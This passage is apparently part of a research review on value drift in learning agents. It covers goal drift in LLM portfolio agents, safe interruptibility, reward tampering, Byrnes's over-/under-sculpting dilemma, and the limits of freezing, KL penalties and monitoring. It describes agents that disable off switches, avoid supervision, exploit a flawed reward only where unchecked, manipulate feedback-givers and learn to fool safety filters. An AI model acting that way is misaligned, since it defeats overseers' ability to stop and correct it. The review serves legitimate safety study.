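|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.151 | 0.185 |
| The same, ignoring the order of the stages | 0.153 | 0.202 |
| The same, using only the last goal | 0.204 | 0.264 |
| Equal chance for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 |

An agent's whole history was a much better guide than its last goal alone. Knowing the order of the stages helped little on average, though the order mattered in particular cases.

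This evidence comes from training, not deployment. The researchers chose when to change the goal, and the agents weren't learning when their preferences were measured. The agents used PPO, and Brown and Young say that they still need to test methods that choose actions by their values, such as DQN. They used one network design, one kind of maze, at most two stages and a single run per training history. The persistence of old goals has mixed implications for Byrnes's argument. It suggests that new rewards may not easily erase what an agent first learned to seek, but if what it learned first was a mistake, correcting the reward later may leave the mistake in place.

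### Drift without value learning

Language-model agents can also stray from their goals, even when their weights are fixed and no TD update takes place. The cause must then be in the context, the text the model receives as input. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) measured this drift in *Technical Report* using a simulated investment fund. Four models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini, acted as portfolio managers with a goal such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies they invested in. They then received emails and news articles that pressured them to pursue a competing goal, such as profit, but never ordered them to switch.

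The main score measures how much less of its budget an agent put into suitable stocks under the pressure than without it. If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the drift is 0.2. With a prompt that simply stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 for the low-emissions goal and from 0.51 to 0.93 for the profit goal. Telling the agents to pursue only their assigned goal and ignore the other reduced drift significantly in every case.

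Another test was closer to Byrnes's worry that means become ends. The agents had to pursue profit as a step toward reducing emissions, then switch back. The longer they had pursued profit, the more they drifted. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 rounds of trading. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs. It did keep a few it should have sold, but only in the hardest conditions. The agents were generally more likely to keep unsuitable stocks than to buy new ones.

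Arike and colleagues altered the context to find out what caused the drift. Replacing the profit phase with an equally long stretch of one repeated token produced much less drift, so the length of the context was not the main cause. When they replaced the agent's own earlier responses with random text, drift grew with the number of such responses. The researchers call this only suggestive evidence that the models were copying the pattern of their past behaviour, and most of the relevant correlations weren't statistically significant.

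These models are now several generations old, and Arike and colleagues advised against using their test to compare newer ones. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tested more recent models in the same trading simulation and found that they held to their goal well under direct pressure. But when the researchers gave them the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often continued in the same direction.

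The TD learner and the language model need different remedies, though they may look alike from outside because both can keep pursuing a means after the reason for it has gone. A fresh context removes the pattern that a fixed model was copying, unless the agent's stored notes bring it back. Restarting a TD learner leaves its learned values in place, and it will keep acting on them until someone resets them or new experience changes them.

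## Human intervention, frozen values and other limits on drift

People who see a TD learner going wrong can stop it, override its actions or switch off its learning, rather than wait for new experience to correct it. But stopping the agent also changes what it experiences, and if it is still learning, it may treat the stop as evidence about its task.

### How a stop enters the value estimates

Suppose the delivery robot can reach a customer through a corridor or by a detour. The corridor route gives a reward of 1 and the detour gives 0.8, with no discounting. On half of the corridor trips, an operator presses a stop button when the robot reaches the corridor entrance, and the trip ends with a reward of 0.

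At the mouth, the robot's table has an entry for "enter", worth 1, and an entry for "stop", worth 0. When the operator presses the button, the robot carries out "stop" and records that as its action. Sarsa and Q-learning treat these two entries alike, but they pass different values back to the junction where the robot chooses its route. Sarsa uses the value of the action the robot actually carries out at the mouth, so its average target for the corridor is

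0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5

Q-learning uses the best available action at the mouth, which is always "enter", so its target stays at 1.

The Sarsa robot therefore learns to take the detour. If its estimate for the corridor starts at 1 and α is 0.1, three stops in a row lower it to 0.9, 0.81 and then 0.73, which is below the detour's 0.8. A greedy robot would switch to the detour at that point, before its estimate for the corridor approached 0.5. The Q-learning robot keeps choosing the corridor however often the operator stops it.

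With the stops included, the corridor brings in only 0.5 per trip, so the Sarsa robot earns more. The operator may still prefer the Q-learning robot if the stops are temporary and unrelated to the corridor's usefulness. An agent with more options than these two routes might learn to avoid stops by disabling the button.

The outcome also depends on what the robot records. If it logs that it chose "enter" and received 0, the value of "enter" falls to an average of 0.5, and the Q-learning robot switches to the detour too. Q-learning ignores a stop only if the program treats it as a different action by the robot rather than as something that happens in the corridor.

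### Safe interruptibility

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a similar problem in a warehouse. A robot earns more for carrying boxes in from outside than for sorting them indoors. When it rains, which is half the time, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, and this gives the robot a reason to stay indoors. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the reward function is correct and ask how to keep the interruptions from biasing what the agent learns. Yudkowsky (2017) summarises the requirement in *Interruptibility*: an interrupted agent "must not learn to avoid future interruptions". Orseau and Armstrong also say that it must not learn to seek them.

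They treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own policy. In state s, the agent chooses action a with probability

θI(s)πᴵᴺᵀ(a|s) + (1 − θI(s))π(a|s)

Here π is the agent's own policy and πᴵᴺᵀ is the policy the interruption imposes, such as standing still. I(s) is the intended probability of an interruption in state s, and θ is a cap on that probability that rises toward 1 over time.

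A learner is safely interruptible if it learns to act as if there would be no more interruptions. This means that, given the history it has actually had, including interruptions, the return its policy would earn if nobody interrupted it again gets ever closer to the best possible return.

Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning has this property and Sarsa doesn't. Their counterexample for Sarsa is an agent that can earn 0.9 per step where nobody interrupts it, or 1 per step on a route where an interruption forces a step with no reward. With γ at 0.5 and without interruptions, the second option is better, worth 2 compared with 1.8 for the first. If interruptions succeed at least half the time, the second is worth less than 1.75, and Sarsa permanently prefers the first. A small change called "Safe Sarsa" fixes this by drawing the next action in the target from the agent's own policy, even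 when an interruption forces a different one. At the corridor entrance, a greedy robot would have chosen "enter", so the target stays at 1.

The proofs require a finite set of states that the agent can always travel between, bounded rewards, and step sizes that shrink as in the convergence results for TD(0). The agent must also keep trying every action in every state while its exploration fades, which is why θ has to start below 1. If interruptions always succeeded, the agent might never learn about its alternatives in the states where they occur. In one suitable schedule, after n visits to a state, ε is 1/√n and θ is 1 − 1/√n. With m actions, the chance of trying any particular one is then at least

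(1/m) × (1/√n) × (1/√n) = 1/(mn)

and these chances add up to infinity over unlimited visits. But after 100 visits, θ is 0.9, so the agent still ignores the button one time in ten. That would be unacceptable for a robot at the top of a staircase.

An engineer could avoid the problem by training the agent first and adding the button afterwards. Orseau and Armstrong say the real difficulty is an agent that keeps learning in a changing environment, but their proof for Q-learning assumes a fixed environment and shrinking step sizes. The proof doesn't cover an agent that tracks a changing environment with a constant step size, although Q-learning would still ignore the stops in the corridor example.

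"Safely Interruptible Agents" also proves a weaker result for an idealised planner. The planner learns to act well in every deterministic environment a computer could simulate, but no real computer could run it. The paper offers this result as a counterexample to the claim that a superintelligent agent would have to resist being shut down. It leaves open whether methods that search directly for a good policy can be made safely interruptible, and how an agent should prepare for an interruption it knows is coming, such as a nightly shutdown.

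Safe interruptibility prevents drift caused by interruptions. It does not correct a faulty reward function, and it may even keep the agent from learning that the operator objects. If the operator stops a robot from doing something harmful that earns reward, the robot will try again at the next opportunity.

### Learners that respond differently to the same override

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extends the analysis to any situation in which the agent's executed action may differ from the one it chose, for example because of a safety constraint or a damaged motor. The paper shows that whether a learner adapts to such changes depends on the equation its estimates satisfy when they settle, and not on whether it is on-policy, as Jan Leike and colleagues had suggested in 2017. Virtual Sarsa, which works like Safe Sarsa, is on-policy but ends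 up with the same policy as Q-learning, an off-policy method that ignores the changes. Empirical Sarsa adapts because it uses the executed action.

They compared these three methods with an evolution strategy, a non-TD method that tries variations of a whole policy and favours those that bring the most total reward.

In one test, a supervisor could prevent the agent from moving unless the agent first disabled its off switch. In another, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its actions would be random. In a third, the agent chose between doing a task in a simulation and doing it in reality, with its choice reversed 10% of the time. Completing the task honestly earned 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting a flaw in the reward function earned 1 more in each case. Whenever the agent reached the real task, the supervisor first ran its policy in the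 simulation. If the policy exploited the flaw there, the supervisor aborted the real task and the agent received a reward of −3.

| Learner | Disables off switch | Drinks whisky | Choice in the third test | Average reward in the third test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes | Real task, exploits in both | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes | Real task, exploits in both | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No | Simulation, exploits in both | 0.6 |
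| Evolution strategy | Yes | No | Real task, exploits only there | 2.7 |

The averages follow from the rewards and the 10% reversals. An agent that chose the real task and always completed it honestly would average 1.8.

Empirical Sarsa avoids supervision by staying where nobody checks. The evolution strategy earns more reward by behaving well in the simulation and exploiting the flawed reward function in reality. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa may be preferable even though they earn the least reward, because the supervisor keeps catching them and learns that the reward function is flawed.

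Agents whose learning methods ignore overrides leave the off switch alone, but they also drink the whisky in the whisky test, because those methods don't account for losing control over later actions. Designers can get the right behaviour in both tests by recording a supervisor's override as a changed action and the whisky's effect as part of the environment. This works only when the change depends solely on the state and the action the agent chose.

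In the third test, each method produced the same policy in all 100 runs, but in the off-switch test, individual virtual Sarsa runs switched back and forth between strategies, and the average tendency to disable the switch rose near the end. Langlois and Everitt attribute this to instability from a fixed step size. An agent that learns throughout its deployment would probably also have one.

### Judging the future by today's reward function

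A capable planner might increase its future rewards by editing the reward function. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter propose a design principle called current-RF (reward function) optimization to prevent this, in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, a post accompanying the paper *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019). The agent scores each imagined future with its current reward function, even if a different one would be in force by then.

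Suppose the delivery robot considers changing its reward to +100 per minute and then standing still. With γ at 0.9, the rewards it would receive have a discounted total of 1,000. Under its current reward function, though, standing still earns −1 per minute, for a discounted total of −10, while an ordinary delivery is worth 6.2. The robot therefore has no reason to make the change.

This assumes that the agent can apply its reward function to futures it only imagines. Neither Byrnes's planner, which relies on learned values, nor a simple TD learner can do that. If somebody else made the edit, the robot would receive the 100 points, and with α at 0.1 its next update would raise the value of standing still by about 10.

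The principle also protects only the function itself. A robot could leave the function alone and still feed it false inputs, for example by showing the camera a picture of a delivered parcel. Designers might try to correct such flaws by having the agent learn its reward function from human feedback while it works. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) warns that the agent then optimises the feedback too, so it may gain by manipulating the people who give it.

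Legitimate corrections raise another difficulty. Suppose the designers want to switch the robot from deliveries to cleaning, which earns nothing under the current function. If the robot predicts that its future self will clean, it has a reason to prevent the switch. If it plans as though it will keep making deliveries even if the function changes, it has no such reason, but its forecasts will be wrong after the switch.

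### Freezing and Byrnes's dilemma

Freezing the values stops noise, misplaced credit and interruptions from changing them. It also preserves every mistake they already contain and prevents them from adjusting when the world changes. A designer could instead freeze a planner's values while its model of the world keeps learning. Byrnes, who had earlier considered continued value updates unavoidable, examines this option in his 2025 essay *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*. He still thinks a capable agent must keep learning how the world works. But he suggests that foresight may achieve much of what value updates do, and that any updates the agent still needs could be kept too weak to override the desires that matter for safety.

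Byrnes describes a dilemma in which both continuing and stopping TD learning can go wrong. Continued learning keeps bringing the agent's desires closer to the reward function, including its flaws. If human approval is part of the reward, the agent may learn to force people to approve. He calls this over-sculpting. Stopping too soon, or under-sculpting, leaves the agent with desires that do not fit the intended reward.

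The robot with the beeping scanner could have either problem. If its designers freeze its weights when the parcel and the beep each have a weight of 5, it will always predict 5 from a beep alone. More experience would correct that. But if the reward function also gives reward for scanning the same parcel twice, more experience could teach the robot to scan one parcel over and over.

Stopping the updates at the right moment would work if the agent learned what its designers meant before it learned the flaws. Statisticians similarly stop fitting a model before it starts to fit the noise in the data. Byrnes doubts that agents learn in this order. An agent would probably learn "don't get caught misleading people" before "don't mislead people", because people's annoyance comes directly from catching it. If so, even the first updates would be wrong.

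Byrnes therefore considers blocking some updates and allowing others. Designers might find a concept such as "human flourishing" inside the agent, give it a very high value, and prevent any other value from growing large enough to compete. Human compassion may be a natural example of selective updating. Byrnes hypothesises that the brain learns to recognise other people's feelings mainly when they are physically present, and that it applies this learning without updating it when they are absent. This would explain why most people don't gradually learn to betray absent friends.

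Selective freezing also has problems. The desires an agent locks in may depend on what it happened to learn first, as they did for some of the maze agents that Brown and Young trained on two goals. Byrnes considers this a minor problem and worries more about concepts whose meaning shifts. For example, helping an unhappy religious fundamentalist lose their faith fits some ideas of human flourishing and conflicts with others. A person would keep consulting their own reactions until they reached a view, but an agent with a fixed value for "flourishing" and no human instincts would have nothing comparable to consult.

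One commenter on the essay objects that the terms "under" and "over" suggest a safe middle, whereas an agent can have both problems at once. The robot that overvalues the beep and also scans parcels twice would be an example. Byrnes says he is offering a way to see the problem and has no plan for solving it.

Another commenter doubts that concepts are so fragile, because language models such as Claude Opus already reason well about unfamiliar moral cases using what they learned from human culture. Byrnes replies that today's language models are basically fine because they learned mainly by imitating people. He expects reinforcement learning to increasingly influence future systems, and eventually systems that don't learn by imitating human data at all. They therefore disagree partly about which kind of AI people will build.

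A third proposal is to raise an AI system as people raise children, with the reward function as only a starting point. Byrnes answers that continued learning would undo much of this upbringing. A mouse that has learned to expect cheese after a smell soon stops expecting it if the cheese stops coming. An agent likewise keeps learning during deployment, when its designers can't control its training. If he is right, a good upbringing can't substitute for a good reward function unless something also limits later updates.

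### Limits that engineers can impose

The simplest limit is a smaller step size, which reduces drift from noise and from isolated misleading experiences but makes the agent adapt more slowly when the world changes. A small step size also can't correct a flawed reward function. The estimates still move toward the wrong values, only more slowly, which gives people more time to notice. The walking robots that adapted well with bounded updates are evidence that such limits keep learning stable, but nobody in that study tested whether the limits also preserve goals.

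A gate allows updates only under certain conditions, for example while a sensor passes its checks. This protects the values from corrupted rewards, but it can also block updates the agent needs. If a program discards every TD error larger than 5, a broken sensor can't do much damage. But if an action loses 100 points once in a thousand tries, the agent will discard that loss too and continue to treat the action as harmless.

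Checkpoints, which are saved copies of the agent, let engineers undo drift from any cause once they have noticed it. Engineers also need an old copy to test whether the agent's goal has changed. Restoring an old copy discards everything useful the agent has learned since. The pendulum agent's saved copies, for example, couldn't cope with later rust. Rollback also doesn't remove the cause of the drift. If the reward function still rewards double scanning, the restored robot can learn to do it again, and it may do so faster if the engineers forget to clear its replay buffer. Behdin and colleagues advise companies to treat checkpoints as "evolving rather than versioned artifacts", which would make rollback harder unless engineers also kept dated copies.

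Developers of language models often use a penalty for departing from a reference policy, usually one whose behaviour they have already examined. The agent maximises its expected value minus β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far its action probabilities are from those of the reference policy. The best policy under this penalty is

π(a|s) ∝ π_ref(a|s) × exp(Q(s, a)/β)

Suppose the reference policy gives a 0.1% chance of scanning a parcel twice, and the agent values scanning twice at 10 and moving on at 6. The agent then scans twice about 0.3% of the time with β at 4, 5% with β at 1, and 75% with β at 0.5. So the penalty limits behaviour that exploits a flaw, but a large enough error in the values can overcome it. The penalty also discourages useful changes, such as switching to the ramp when the lift becomes slow. If engineers keep replacing the reference policy with the latest policy,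 many small changes can still add up.

Byrnes thinks this kind of penalty is largely unrelated to his problem, because it restrains an agent's behaviour but lets its desires change. In an actor-critic agent, the critic's values could drift far while the penalty kept the actor in place, and the drift would begin to show when someone relaxed the penalty. He also thinks a very capable agent would need to act in ways nobody had tried before, which a strong penalty would prevent. The case for the penalty comes from training language models, where the learned reward is reliable only for behaviour similar to what people have rated. Experience with those models is weaker evidence about an agent that keeps learning values on its own for months.

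Continual monitoring, which Behdin and colleagues recommend, can catch drift from any source if the drift affects something people measure. Lyft's switchback tests and Cursor's discovery that Composer was making fewer edits show that companies can do this at scale, though both measured performance rather than goals. Rare failures are harder to catch. If an agent misbehaves on one trip in a thousand, a test of 500 trips has a 61% chance of missing it, and even if the agent passes a sound test, later updates may make the result out of date. When monitoring finds a problem, a fallback policy can take over, but it may also be out of date, as the frozen walking policy was after each change.

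A takeover by the fallback policy is an interruption, so a learner like empirical Sarsa may learn to avoid the places where takeovers happen. Some learners can also defeat the monitor. Langlois and Everitt cite a 2018 experiment by William Saunders and colleagues in which an agent learned to fool a filter meant to block its dangerous actions. Engineers can keep takeovers out of the value updates, as Safe Sarsa does with interruptions, but then the agent won't learn from a takeover that it was doing something wrong.
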